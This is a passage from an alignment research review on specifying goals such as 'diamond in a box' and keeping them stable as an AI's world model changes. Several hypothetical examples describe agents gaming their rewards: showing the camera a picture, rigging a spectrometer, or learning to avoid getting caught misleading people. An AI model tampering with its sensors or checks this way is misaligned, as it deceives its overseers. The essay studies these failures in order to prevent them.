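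An earlier object-based system, *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), had a language model write the reward function as a short program, based on a description of an Atari game and the types of object in it. For *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a road, the model wrote a program that gives 1 point for reaching the top, subtracts 1 for hitting a car and adds a little for progress. In two of four games, agents trained on these programs performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. People can read the programs and check them for mistakes. A simpler version of the system wrote a *Freeway* program that failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent didn't learn the game. OCALM's model wrote its program in one go, whereas other systems have the model revise its code after seeing the results.

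### Turning the sentence into a reward machine

Some goals have several stages or conditions, which a similarity score handles poorly. A reward machine is a formal way to write them down. It has a finite set of stages, and a list of propositions that can be true or false at each moment. One rule gives the next stage, based on the current stage and the propositions that are true, and another gives the reward. For the diamond laboratory, a user might write:

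| Stage | Condition for moving on | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Box open | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Diamond in box | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Diamond in box and lid closed | End | 1 |

The machine doesn't specify how to tell whether there is diamond in the box. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues train a classifier to do this, using recorded episodes in which every state has a label for each proposition. At each step, the classifier labels each proposition true or false, the machine moves to the next stage if the conditions for doing so are met, and the agent learns from the resulting reward.

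An agent that moves at random may never put anything in the box and so never receive a reward. Li, Klassen and colleagues therefore also estimate, for each proposition, how close the agent is to making it true and how close to making it false. They combine these estimates by taking the lowest value for "and" and the highest for "or". If "diamond in box" has a value of 0.7 and "lid closed" has 0.9, then "diamond in box and lid closed" gets 0.7. This value is too high when meeting one condition interferes with meeting the other, as it does here, since the agent must open the lid to put the diamond in. But three propositions then need only six estimates, although they can form 256 logically different conditions.

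The method worked well with little data. In a simulated robot world with two drawers and three boxes, the researchers recorded 350 episodes, none of which involved more than one box. The agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in a given order every time. Without the estimates of closeness, it scored zero on all three robot tasks. An agent trained instead on a network that predicted the reward for each whole task directly also scored zero, even though its predicted rewards were high.

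The user can also describe the goal in ordinary language. OpenAI's o3 model translated descriptions of the reward for a simpler grid world into reward machines without examples. The machine's logic is exact, but as Li, Klassen and colleagues point out, its propositions may still be ambiguous. A classifier for "diamond in box" trained only on cases where the diamond is in plain view would have the same weakness as a probe trained that way.

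### What the tests could detect

These systems connect words to situations, but to judge how far they solve the concept-location problem, we need to know whether the goal was in view and where the researchers got the true answer.

| System | What the reward is computed from | Was the goal in view? | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded World Model | Predicted video | Yes | The simulator's state, or a person watching the real arm |
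| LAGO | Predicted image features | Almost always | The simulator |
| StateFactory | Written descriptions from the simulator | There was no camera | Progress along an expert's solution, or the simulator |
| OCALM | The game's own list of objects | Yes | The game score |
| Reward machines | Classified states | Usually, but a box could start in a closed drawer | A hand-written labelling program |

The tests of StateFactory and OCALM supplied much of the information about what was in the environment. In the block-stacking part of StateFactory's test, a program translated the simulator's internal facts into sentences, and the language model turned the sentences back into facts. OCALM's object list also came from the game, as Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that a language model can work out what a goal requires when it is given an accurate description of the environment.

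The planners that use images had the harder task of recognising objects themselves, but their rewards depend on how things will look. LAGO's latent states are the features of single images, and the Grounded World Model predicts the representation of a video. Both therefore use R(o) rather than R(s), so closing the lid on a full box would lower their score.

In the robot task that came closest to having a hidden goal, the agent had to lift a green box, first opening a drawer if the box was inside. It scored 0.61 out of 1 on average. This is encouraging, but the agent was rewarded only when the box was out of the drawer. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state, so the result doesn't show that the agent could infer a closed drawer's contents from a camera image.

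### A box of diamonds or a picture of one

An agent that scores scenes by how closely they match a sentence might again put a picture in front of the camera. An embedding model could detect the paper, but that might not be enough to prevent this. Suppose an embedding had just three numbers, for how strongly the scene shows diamonds, a box and printed paper. The instruction's embedding would be (1, 1, 0), because it mentions diamonds and a box but not paper.

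| Predicted scene | Embedding before scaling | Similarity to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Box full of diamonds | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Picture of a full box | (1, 1, 0.4) | 0.96 |
| Box half full of diamonds | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| Empty box | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 |

This model can distinguish real diamonds from a picture of them, and an agent that could fill the box with diamonds would do so. But an agent that could only half fill it would put up the picture instead. To prevent this, the model must also count the difference between diamonds and a picture of them as more important than any shortage of diamonds.

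If the picture fills the camera's view, the camera image can be identical to that of a full box. No embedding model could then tell the picture from a full box using the image alone. The same is true of good cut glass.

A video gives the model more to go on. The Grounded World Model's prediction covers the movement as well as its result, so the clip might show the arm holding up a sheet of paper. But once the picture is in place, the next clip starts from an image of a full box. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, make more use of movement. They point out that a failed attempt can look like a late stage of a successful one, for example when a robot stalls near its goal. Their system predicts how the latent state would change if the task were going well, and compares this with the change that took place. The core of the score is

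cos(actual change, predicted change) × exp(−|log(predicted size/actual size)|),

and the system subtracts a further penalty of up to 0.3 when the sizes differ. A change in nearly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.9, but twice the expected size scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Hanging up a picture changes the scene very differently from adding stones one by one, so this score would probably be low while the agent hung it. However, the system would also give a low score to a good method that nobody had demonstrated. The system still compares images, so an agent could score well by showing the camera a convincing film of stones going into the box.

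### Whether trained models already know the difference

The best reply is that models trained on vast amounts of text and video already distinguish things from depictions of them. Captions mention photographs, drawings, toys and replicas, and people write about forgeries and stage props. A user could also ask for "real diamonds, not a picture".

Some of the robot results support this. When told to pick up the object that was "neither a toy nor a container", the Grounded World Model chose the banana in every trial. On the real arm, it put an object in "the container made of paper" in four out of five trials. The model can therefore use words for materials and simple exclusions, at least when the objects are in plain view. The large difference between embedding models also suggests that better ones could make finer distinctions.

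WISER required the planner to treat pictures as the things they show. One instruction asks for a cube to go on "the furniture for sleeping", and the correct place is a printed picture of a bed. Other instructions name a country to mean its flag, or a company to mean its logo. This reading is sensible when the table holds only pictures, but it means that the 87 per cent success rate is no evidence that the planner would prefer a real bed to a picture of one. In a separate test, the instructions did say "the image of", and the planner found the right photograph in all four cases. But there was no real dog or banana on the table, so the correct answer would have been the same without those words.

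None of these experiments put an object next to a picture of it and asked for the real one. The agents also had no way to raise their scores by tampering with the camera's view. The WISER planner, for example, chose among 12 movements that people had designed for moving cubes, none of which blocked the camera. Even without tampering, a tiny difference in score could decide which object the planner chose. When Li, Feng and colleagues moved the camera to the opposite side of the table, the planner failed all five trials of "the yellow object" because the wrong object scored 0.002 higher than the banana. An agent that could search millions of plans would be far more likely to find one that scores slightly too high.

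Captions are also limited as a source of knowledge because people write them from what they see, or think they see. If a picture is good enough to fool people, the natural caption is "a box full of diamonds", and a model that has learned to predict captions would predict the same one. This is the human simulator again. The model might well have learned that such pictures exist, but that affects the score only if it changes the embedding.

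StateFactory's language model updates the object list from the previous list, the latest observation and the agent's last action, so it could keep "location: in the box" for a diamond after the lid closes, which an image score can't do. If the last action was to hang a picture in front of the camera, the model could add "picture of diamonds, location: in front of the lens" without listing any diamonds in the box. With a similarity of 0.8 between "picture of diamonds" and "diamonds", and 0.4 between the two locations, the picture's score would be only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. This meets Hibbard's requirement that the agent infer the state from a record that includes its own actions. But the method depends on the language model describing the scene correctly when the camera is misleading, and Shen and colleagues tested it only on descriptions from the simulator.

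## Keeping the goal when the world model changes

A reward function attached to a learned model refers to particular parts of that model, and further learning can change what those parts represent. Suppose an engineer finds that an agent's model stores the grams of diamond in the box as one number, h₁, and the grams of glass as another, h₂. The engineer sets f(s) = h₁. Later the agent starts storing the total weight of the stones as h₁ and the proportion that is diamond as h₂. A box with 10 grams of diamond and 30 grams of glass used to score 10. The same box now scores 40, and the agent can raise the score by buying glass. The grams of diamond can still be calculated from the model, since 40 × 0.25 = 10, but f now has to multiply h₁ by h₂. A new linear probe could only approximate that product.

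*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. Classical physics defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model whose basic objects don't include atoms, the old definition no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal into the new model.

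A more efficient encoding is likely to disturb the goal sooner than a change in physics like the one in the example. Physicists have revised their account of what a carbon atom is made of only a few times since 1900, but an agent that keeps learning might revise its encoding of carbon every day.

Forbidding such changes would make the agent learn poorly or force new facts into the old format, as AIXI-atomic did. A goal defined by sensor readings would survive them because the format of the readings stays the same, but de Blanc rejects this option because the agent could manipulate the readings.

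### From carbon atoms to six protons

Suppose the agent starts with the chemistry of 1900, in which carbon is a basic kind of atom, and its goal depends on the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Then it learns that atoms have nuclei. A chemist would conclude that carbon atoms were always atoms with six protons in the nucleus and that bonds were always pairs of shared electrons, and would keep counting. Attaching the old goal to the new model in this way is called rebinding. The new rule counts atoms with six protons that share electrons with four others of the same kind, and it gives the same total as the old rule for every stone the agent has seen.

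Rebinding also raises questions that the old model could not express. For example, a tiny fraction of carbon nuclei have eight neutrons. These carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds as other carbon and can make diamond, but they are radioactive, and half of them turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. "Carbon" could now mean any nucleus with six protons, or only a stable one. The chemist of 1900 had no view on which meaning was right, because neutrons had not yet been discovered.

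The right way to rebind "carbon" depends on what somebody wants the diamond for. A jeweller would not want a radioactive ring, but engineers have made diamond from carbon-14 because its radioactivity can power batteries meant to last thousands of years. More physics would not settle whether carbon-14 should count, because physics describes both options well.

This matters little for "diamond", but the same thing can happen with "person". Once a model describes minds as collections of brain regions and abilities, the agent has to decide whether a chimpanzee, which has a smaller frontal cortex and no human-like language, counts as a person. Any formula that redefines "person" in terms of those parts will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, even if its author never thought about them.

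Treating the borderline cases separately may help. Even if carbon had only one isotope, we would still have the technical problem of translating "carbon atom" into "nucleus with six protons", and a general method might solve it.

### A corridor with an extra cell

Kosoy's agent considered only hypotheses that already came with a map from their states to the states of a rough model. De Blanc tries to compute such a map from the two models.

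Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models. Call the old model 0 and the new one 1. A map φ assigns to each new state j a probability distribution over the old states i, and the new state's utility is the average

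U₁(j) = Σ φ(i | j) U₀(i), summed over the old states.

A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc wants the maps to depend only on how the models behave, and not on what anyone has named the states. If the models are nearly identical in structure, φ should be nearly one-to-one. The criterion is that each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. Reading the products from right to left, this means

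ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ ψ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x.

The sensor readings should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows when the translated prediction gives a low probability to something that is likely under the other model. A program then searches for the φ and ψ with the smallest total divergence.

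In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 anywhere else. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. The sensible reaction is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows that one might, at a stretch, defend standing one cell short of it, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

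The program used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the mismatch. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent walks to the right end. The map would also carry over a goal with more levels of value. If the old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

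No map could make the two models agree completely, because crossing the corridor takes four steps in the new model and three in the old one. In the new model, a step right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4. Predicting the same step through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and cell 5 a probability of 0.50. Translating the middle cell into the old model and back returns the middle cell only 28 per cent of the time. The two end cells come back unchanged, and the goal is at one of them.

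The program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve even though a better map exists. Anybody can see which result is sensible in a corridor, but nobody would know the right answer in advance for a large learned model. The maps also become too large. The two maps for the corridor contain 40 probabilities, while those between two models with 20 yes-or-no variables, and so about a million states each, would contain over two trillion. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies, and leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths and new sensors.

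The corridor is also an easy case because the right end has a unique sensor reading, so matching the readings nearly determines where the goal is. Diamond under a closed lid has no such reading, so the method would have to rely on diamond behaving in the new model as it did in the old one. If the old model had separate states for diamond and cut glass but predicted the same behaviour for both, the criterion could not distinguish them.

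### Easier and harder changes

One method may not cover every change of model. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, splits the problem into kinds that need different tools.

| Kind of change | Example | What might carry the goal across |
|---|---|---|
| More detail, with a law linking old and new terms | Heat becomes the movement of molecules | The linking law |
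| More detail, but one old term covers many new ones | Different brain states all count as pain | Evidence from behaviour, perhaps with some theory |
| A new theory with different concepts | Mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's | An understanding of both theories |
| A wider or narrower setting | A language program starts to take in punctuation | Comparing success under the old and new models |
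| A change in social meaning | "Human" when people have artificial organs | Evidence from how people speak and act |

The first kind is the easiest and the third the hardest, because rival theories can fit the same observations even when their concepts don't correspond. Pärnpuu grants that most real cases mix several kinds. Carbon is a mixed case because "six protons" is a linking law of the easiest sort, but choosing between that law and a stricter one depends on people's purposes, as it does with social concepts.

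For a change of setting, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate its work under both models and keep the one that achieves the goal better. This is risky if the change also disturbed the measure of success. In the diamond and glass example, the new encoding raised the score from 10 to 40, so the agent would have kept it, mistaking the error for progress. Pärnpuu acknowledges that a damaged measure may keep producing plausible results.

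Some goals, like collecting phlogiston, have no counterpart in a better model. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval engineer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to kill them. No law connects "witch" to "bacterium", so somebody has to go back to the reason for the goal, which was to fight disease.

Pärnpuu also reproduces a ranking, by danger, of what a crisis might do to a utility function. The ranking comes from Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher. The danger is low if the crisis scrambles the function so thoroughly that the agent can no longer affect its score. Armstrong thinks the danger is greatest if the crisis adds a lot of noise to the function, because the change would be hard for people to detect.

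### Asking an expert

An agent that is unsure how to carry its goal over could ask someone. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) built an agent that does this when its model lacks a variable. Their example is a barley farm. The agent knows about grain, fertiliser, yield and protein, and thinks its reward depends on yield and protein. One year the crop comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent has to add the fungus to its model, add fungicide to its list of possible actions, and work out how both affect everything else.

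The agent can also notice that its reward function leaves something out. If two harvests have the same yield and protein but earn different rewards, the reward must depend on something else. The agent then asks the expert what else its reward depends on. The answer might be bad publicity, which becomes a new input to the reward function. Each of the expert's messages contains at most one new term, because the number of possible causal structures grows very quickly when a message contains several.

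Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten random decision problems. Each had 21 yes-or-no variables and a reward from 0 to 50 that depended on five of them. The agent started out knowing one action and one outcome, and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mixture of its own trials and the expert's messages. The table shows how much reward its policy lost per decision compared with the best possible policy, for the problems where it did best and worst.

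| Agent | Loss on the best problem | Loss on the worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knew all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Started with two and learned others | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| The same, but dropped its earlier conclusions with each new variable | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Started with two and never added any | 1.85 | 3.05 |

Learning new variables removed most of the loss, and carrying old conclusions over into the enlarged model also helped. More advice sometimes made the agent do worse. An expert who interrupted at almost every mistake sent up to 15 times as many messages, and each message took the place of a trial. On the best problem, the agent's total reward fell from about 70,000 to 49,000, and its final policy was slightly worse. On the barley farm, the agent reached a nearly optimal policy, but in one run that the researchers examined, it had still not discovered weeds or insect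 infestation, neither of which affects the reward directly.

These are good results for a problem that most learning methods ignore, but the set-up removes much of what makes the diamond problem difficult. The agent receives the correct reward after every trial, so the expert only has to explain a number that something else has already computed. Once the agent hears a new word, it can observe the thing the word refers to, so it doesn't have to locate the concept in its world model. The expert is always truthful and competent, and each decision takes a single step. Most importantly, the agent only ever adds variables, such as fungus, that leave the meaning of "yield" unchanged. In the diamond problem, an agent that learns about nuclei replaces the carbon atom in its model.

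Asking its programmers also requires the agent to find them again in the new model, and that search can fail just as the search for diamond can. The agent could reduce this risk by asking before it gives up the old model. But it would then have to explain the new model in terms people understand, which is the translation it needed help with.

Byrnes (2025), in a comment on *Reward Function Design*, points out that mathematical proposals usually don't explain which variables in a learned model correspond to a human or a shutdown switch. A reader had suggested avoiding the issue by making an AI risk-averse and paying it for good work, so that nobody needs to know what it values. That might make the AI safer to deal with, but the AI would still have to recognise a payment in its own model, and it would make diamond only as long as someone paid it to.

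### Extending a concept to new cases

People often stretch a concept to fit new circumstances. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went together. With heart surgery, a heart could stop without the other two following. A police AI with the old definition would count transplant patients as dead and arrest their surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this breakdown "model splintering". They call the repair "concept extrapolation", which means extending the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

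A reward function can be said to splinter when different versions of it fit all the old labels but give different values for something in the new world model. Suppose that every stone in the labelled examples was either a hard, sparkling crystal of carbon or a piece of dull, soft rock, and that a richer model represents hardness, sparkle and composition separately. A reward for "hard and sparkling" and a reward for "crystalline carbon" both fit all the old labels. If the new model predicts that these properties will keep occurring together, it doesn't matter which reward the agent uses. But if the model includes moissanite, which is hard and sparkling but contains silicon, the two rewards give different values for it, and the original reward function has splintered.

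The agent can check for this by scoring each plan with several natural extensions of the old reward. Suppose there are two extensions, and one plan yields 20 grams of diamond while another yields 100 grams of moissanite. The diamond plan scores 20 on both extensions, while the moissanite plan scores 100 on one and 0 on the other. Averaging the scores would favor the wrong material, as it did with silicon. A cautious agent could instead compare the plans by their lowest scores, 20 and 0, and choose diamond.

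No definition yet specifies which extensions of the reward count as "natural". A reward for "crystalline carbon, except in stones dug up after today" also fits every old label. If the agent considers such odd extensions, every plan that uses new stones has a worst-case score of zero, and caution keeps the agent from acting. But the right extension may be missing if the agent considers too few.

Trained systems do pick the wrong extension. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. An image classifier that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs was actually recognising the chest drains used to treat them. There has been some progress with images. An algorithm called ACE learned from smiling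 faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue one, and it separated expression from colour even though colour is a much simpler feature. But people had chosen those two features in advance, and a new world model may divide a concept in ways nobody expected.

### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

Franklin and colleagues consider continual retraining essential for keeping a system's concepts up to date with the world. But retraining also teaches an agent the faults in its reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for the brain-like AI he has in mind. Nobody has built such an AI, so he supports his argument with examples rather than experiments.

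The AI has two learning processes. One improves its world model, and the other adjusts its desires to match a reward function. As the second runs longer, the desires match the reward function more closely, so the AI increasingly wants whatever the function wrongly rewards. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, an agent rewarded when its camera shows diamond will come to want pictures of diamond once it has tried putting one in front of the camera.

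The engineers could switch off the second process once the agent wants diamond and before it has tried the picture. The agent might even arrange this itself, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't acquire a taste for them. But desires that stop adjusting are under-sculpted, which causes two other problems. The smaller is that the result depends on which desires the agent happened to acquire first. The larger is concept extrapolation. Suppose "diamond" has a value of 10 when the engineers stop the process. The agent later replaces that concept in its model with two finer ones, gem diamond and industrial diamond, which both start with a value of zero. The agent may then be indifferent to everything it used to want. Byrnes also thinks it might form new preferences more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. Turning the process back on would give the new concepts a value,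 but it would also make the picture attractive again.

A compromise is to update desires only in some situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion works like this. In his account, the brain's detector for other people learns only when the senses show that someone is there, but it keeps working when nobody is, so people don't unlearn their concern for absent friends. In the laboratory, the engineers could let the agent's desires change only on days when a mineralogist opens the box. The agent would then learn nothing from a false image, but a concept that broke up between inspections would still have no value until the next one.

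The usual remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training early, assume that the intended goal is simpler than the faulty one and that the system learns it first. Byrnes doubts this because "don't mislead people" is not obviously simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and the second is more closely tied to how people react.

Byrnes also suspects that people underestimate the problem because of how they use words like "flourishing". Someone who asks whether a strange new way of life counts as human flourishing is partly asking whether it seems good, and consults their own moral feelings, so the concept seems to extend to new cases by itself. An AI without those feelings has only its learned associations, which may conflict. One reader disagreed, arguing that models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about somewhat unfamiliar cases, and that people learn much of their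 morality from culture instead of instinct. This is a fair point about today's models, but Byrnes replies in a footnote that such cases are more familiar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

Another option is to give the AI a goal so precise that no change in its world model could make the goal ambiguous. Byrnes argues that such a concept would be worth using only if it stayed precise in every future the AI could bring about, was safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and helped society withstand other, dangerous AIs. He knows of no concept that meets all three conditions. Diamond comes close to meeting the first but fails the second, because a powerful AI that wanted only diamonds would not be safe.

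## Defining the goal by what an experiment would show

A goal that didn't refer to any part of a model wouldn't need rebinding when the model changed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) proposes stating goals as experiments. For the box, the experiment might be to take out every stone, test each one in a Raman spectrometer and weigh the diamonds. The reward at any moment is whatever the experiment would show if it started then. The agent rarely has to carry out the experiment, because any model that predicts observations also predicts the result.

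### A reward that no experiment can reveal

Kosoy begins with an example of a goal that no agent could learn to achieve. In the laboratory, this could be a sealed box with two levers. One lever leaves a diamond in the box and the other leaves the box empty, whatever was there before. The agent earns 0.5 in the starting position, then 1 at each step when the box holds a diamond and 0 when it doesn't. It doesn't know which lever is which, and nothing it can perceive depends on what is in the box.

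The agent knows how much each state is worth, and it can undo any mistake by pulling the other lever once. But it learns nothing from pulling the levers, no matter how many times it does so. If it starts out thinking that each lever is equally likely to be the right one, it will always think so, and it will expect half a point per step whatever it does.

Regret measures how much reward the agent loses through this ignorance. It is the total reward that an agent who knew the true environment from the start could expect, minus the total this agent can expect, averaged over the environments it considers possible. Suppose a reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ of its value, with γ = 0.99. The informed agent gets 0.5 + 99 = 99.5 and the ignorant one expects 50, so the regret is 49.5. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more and a good learner's regret becomes a negligible share of the total,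 but here it stays at about half.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed, doesn't solve the problem. This is the same average over beliefs that let the agent score a dark box overnight. Kosoy shows that the replacement leaves the expected total of every plan unchanged, so the agent with the levers still expects 50. But the regret falls to zero, because the replacement reward is 0.5 at every step for the informed agent too. That agent knows how its observations will turn out, but its reward is calculated as if it didn't know which lever works. So a proof of low regret under the replacement reward would not show that an agent can learn to get diamond.

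Being unable to see a reward is a milder problem than being unable to investigate it. Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity. She will probably never see the people she helps, but somebody could check on them. The contents of the sealed box are more like a deity whose existence makes no difference to anything. Kosoy proposes attaching rewards only to differences that some course of action could reveal.

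### States defined by their responses

An instrumental state describes how the environment would respond to every course of action. Kosoy builds it up from a one-step state, which gives the probability of each observation after each possible action. A two-step state also gives, for each action and observation, the one-step state that would follow. The full instrumental state extends this to infinitely many steps.

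Two situations are the same instrumental state if they would respond identically to everything the agent could do, so the two possible contents of the sealed box count as one state. Diamond and glass under an ordinary lid are different states, because the agent could lift the lid and test the stones. Diamond and moissanite are different states for an agent with a Raman spectrometer, but they could be the same state for an agent with only a thermal probe.

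An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state and has to meet two conditions. It must be continuous, which means that responses far enough in the future make hardly any difference. It must also be affine, so that a mixture of two states μ and ν is worth the corresponding average:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν).

The second condition is justified because no experiment can distinguish such a mixture from a lottery between the two states, and a lottery's value is the average value of its prizes.

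This condition can rule out goals that sound reasonable. Suppose the box holds one stone, and the agent has only two ways to examine it. The agent can burn the stone to see whether it is carbon, or grind it down to see whether it is hard. Either test destroys the stone, so the agent cannot do both.

| Stone | Carbon? | Hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Graphite | Yes | No |
| Moissanite | No | Yes |
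| Glass | No | No |

A stone that is equally likely to be diamond or glass has a 50 per cent chance of a "yes" on either test, and so does a stone that is equally likely to be graphite or moissanite. Since the agent can run only one of the tests, it can't tell these two lotteries apart, and they must have the same value. The rewards for diamond and glass must therefore add up to the same total as those for graphite and moissanite, which rules out giving 1 for diamond and 0 for the other three. This restriction would not apply to an agent that could split the stone and run one test on each half.

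### Every such reward is an experiment

Kosoy's main theorem is that instrumental rewards and experiments are equivalent. An experiment here is a rule for choosing actions that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for each record of actions and observations the rule could produce. The average score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function, and every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 exactly equals the average score of some experiment.

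In the single-stone example, the agent could toss a coin, burn the stone on heads and grind it on tails, and score 1 for a "yes". Diamond always scores 1 and glass always scores 0. Graphite and moissanite each score 1 half the time, so their average reward is 0.5, and the totals match, as they should.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but a single run can be far off. For graphite, the coin toss gives either 0 or 1, never 0.5. In the general theorem, scores can range from −2 to 2 even though the reward stays between 0 and 1.

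The experiment estimates the reward for the state in which it began, which matters when the experiment disturbs that state. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and controls a closed box with levers. The box contains scrap metal, mechanical arms that can bend it, and mice that run around causing damage. The levers make sounds that give some idea of what is happening. The agent can also open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the arms thrash and ruin whatever they have made.

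An agent rewarded for seeing paperclips would have to keep opening the shutter. With an instrumental reward, the agent gets a high reward for a closed box full of paperclips because opening the shutter would reveal them. It can therefore look now and then to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed.

### Balls of unknown weight

A reward can also be hidden even when the agent sees the whole state. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees every ball's colour, size and position, but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can find out by experiment.

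Suppose the robot sorts one ball per step and earns a point for each ball in the correct bin, but never sees its score. At first it thinks gold and silver are equally likely to be heavier. Comparing two balls takes ten steps and gives the wrong answer one time in five because the robot's arm is unsteady. The robot makes a fixed number of comparisons, then sorts by the majority answer for the remaining time. A robot that knew from the start which was heavier would earn a point at every step.

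| Comparisons | Chance of the right answer | Regret over 1,000 steps | Regret over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 208 | 2,008 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 101 | 401 |
| 15 | 0.996 | 154 | 192 |

Seven comparisons are best for the short job and fifteen for the long one, because a wrong answer would spoil more work in the long job. With the best number in each case, regret falls from about 10 per cent of the possible points to about 2 per cent. With the sealed box, it stays at half of the possible points.

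Kosoy proves a general guarantee of this kind. The algorithm in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, runs the reward experiment, and then picks again. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most

C × [ (τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) ]^(1/3),

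where C is a fixed constant. Here t is the longest time the experiment takes on average, and τ is the most the agent can lose by being in a bad state instead of a good one. D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. Ignoring the logarithm, planning over a period 1,000 times as long reduces the guaranteed regret per step by a factor of 10. When the agent can see its reward, the corresponding bound has a square root and the factor is about 32.

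The guarantee holds only if τ is finite, which rules out environments with irreversible disasters, such as grinding up the only diamond in existence. It describes what happens in the limit, and Kosoy warns that another term, which depends on the variety of possible dynamics, could be large in realistic models. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it covers the balls but not the shuttered box or diamond under a closed lid. Kosoy left hidden states for later work.

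### One goal for every world model

Any model that predicts observations determines an instrumental state for each of its own states. Write I(s) for the responses the model predicts from state s. The function the engineer has been looking for is then

f(s) = R(I(s)),

and the agent can compute it by simulating the experiment from s and averaging the scores. Nobody has to find diamond among the model's variables. The change of encoding that raised a box's score from 10 to 40 by counting its glass as diamond would now leave the score at 10, because the model would still predict the same readings from the spectrometer and the scales. De Blanc needed a map from the new model to the old one, whereas this goal already has a value in both.

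This is the most attractive feature of Kosoy's approach, but it requires a model that can predict the whole experiment. An agent couldn't use a model like MuZero's, which doesn't predict observations, to work out what a spectrometer would show. Simulation also takes time. If the experiment lasts 50 steps and the agent averages 100 simulated runs, scoring one state takes 5,000 predictions, and a planner may have to score millions of states.

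Someone must also choose the experiment. Kosoy would like to start from a reward defined in one familiar model and extend it to all instrumental states, but there are many ways to do this. In the example with the two destructive tests, a mineralogist who says only that diamond is worth 1 and glass 0 leaves the values of graphite and moissanite open. Burning the stone and scoring carbon gives 1 for graphite and 0 for moissanite, while grinding it and scoring hardness gives 0 for graphite and 1 for moissanite. Kosoy suggests preferring the experiment with the shortest description, but these two descriptions are about equally short. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) still lists as the drawback of these rewards that there is no simple, natural way to specify them.

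An agent may also be able to fool the experiment. Putting a picture in front of the camera doesn't help the agent if the experiment tests the stones in a spectrometer. But if the agent alters the spectrometer to report diamond for everything, a box of glass earns full reward, because the experiment would show diamond. The experiment could start by testing a piece of known glass, but the agent might alter the spectrometer to report glass for that piece only. A better experiment makes cheating harder, as a better sensor does.

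Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the agent's history and the instrumental state. Such a reward could subtract points if the agent had touched the spectrometer. However, an agent that lost its records might never be able to estimate its reward again. This class of rewards is also so broad that every behaviour is optimal for at least one of them.

### Goals that outlast the agent

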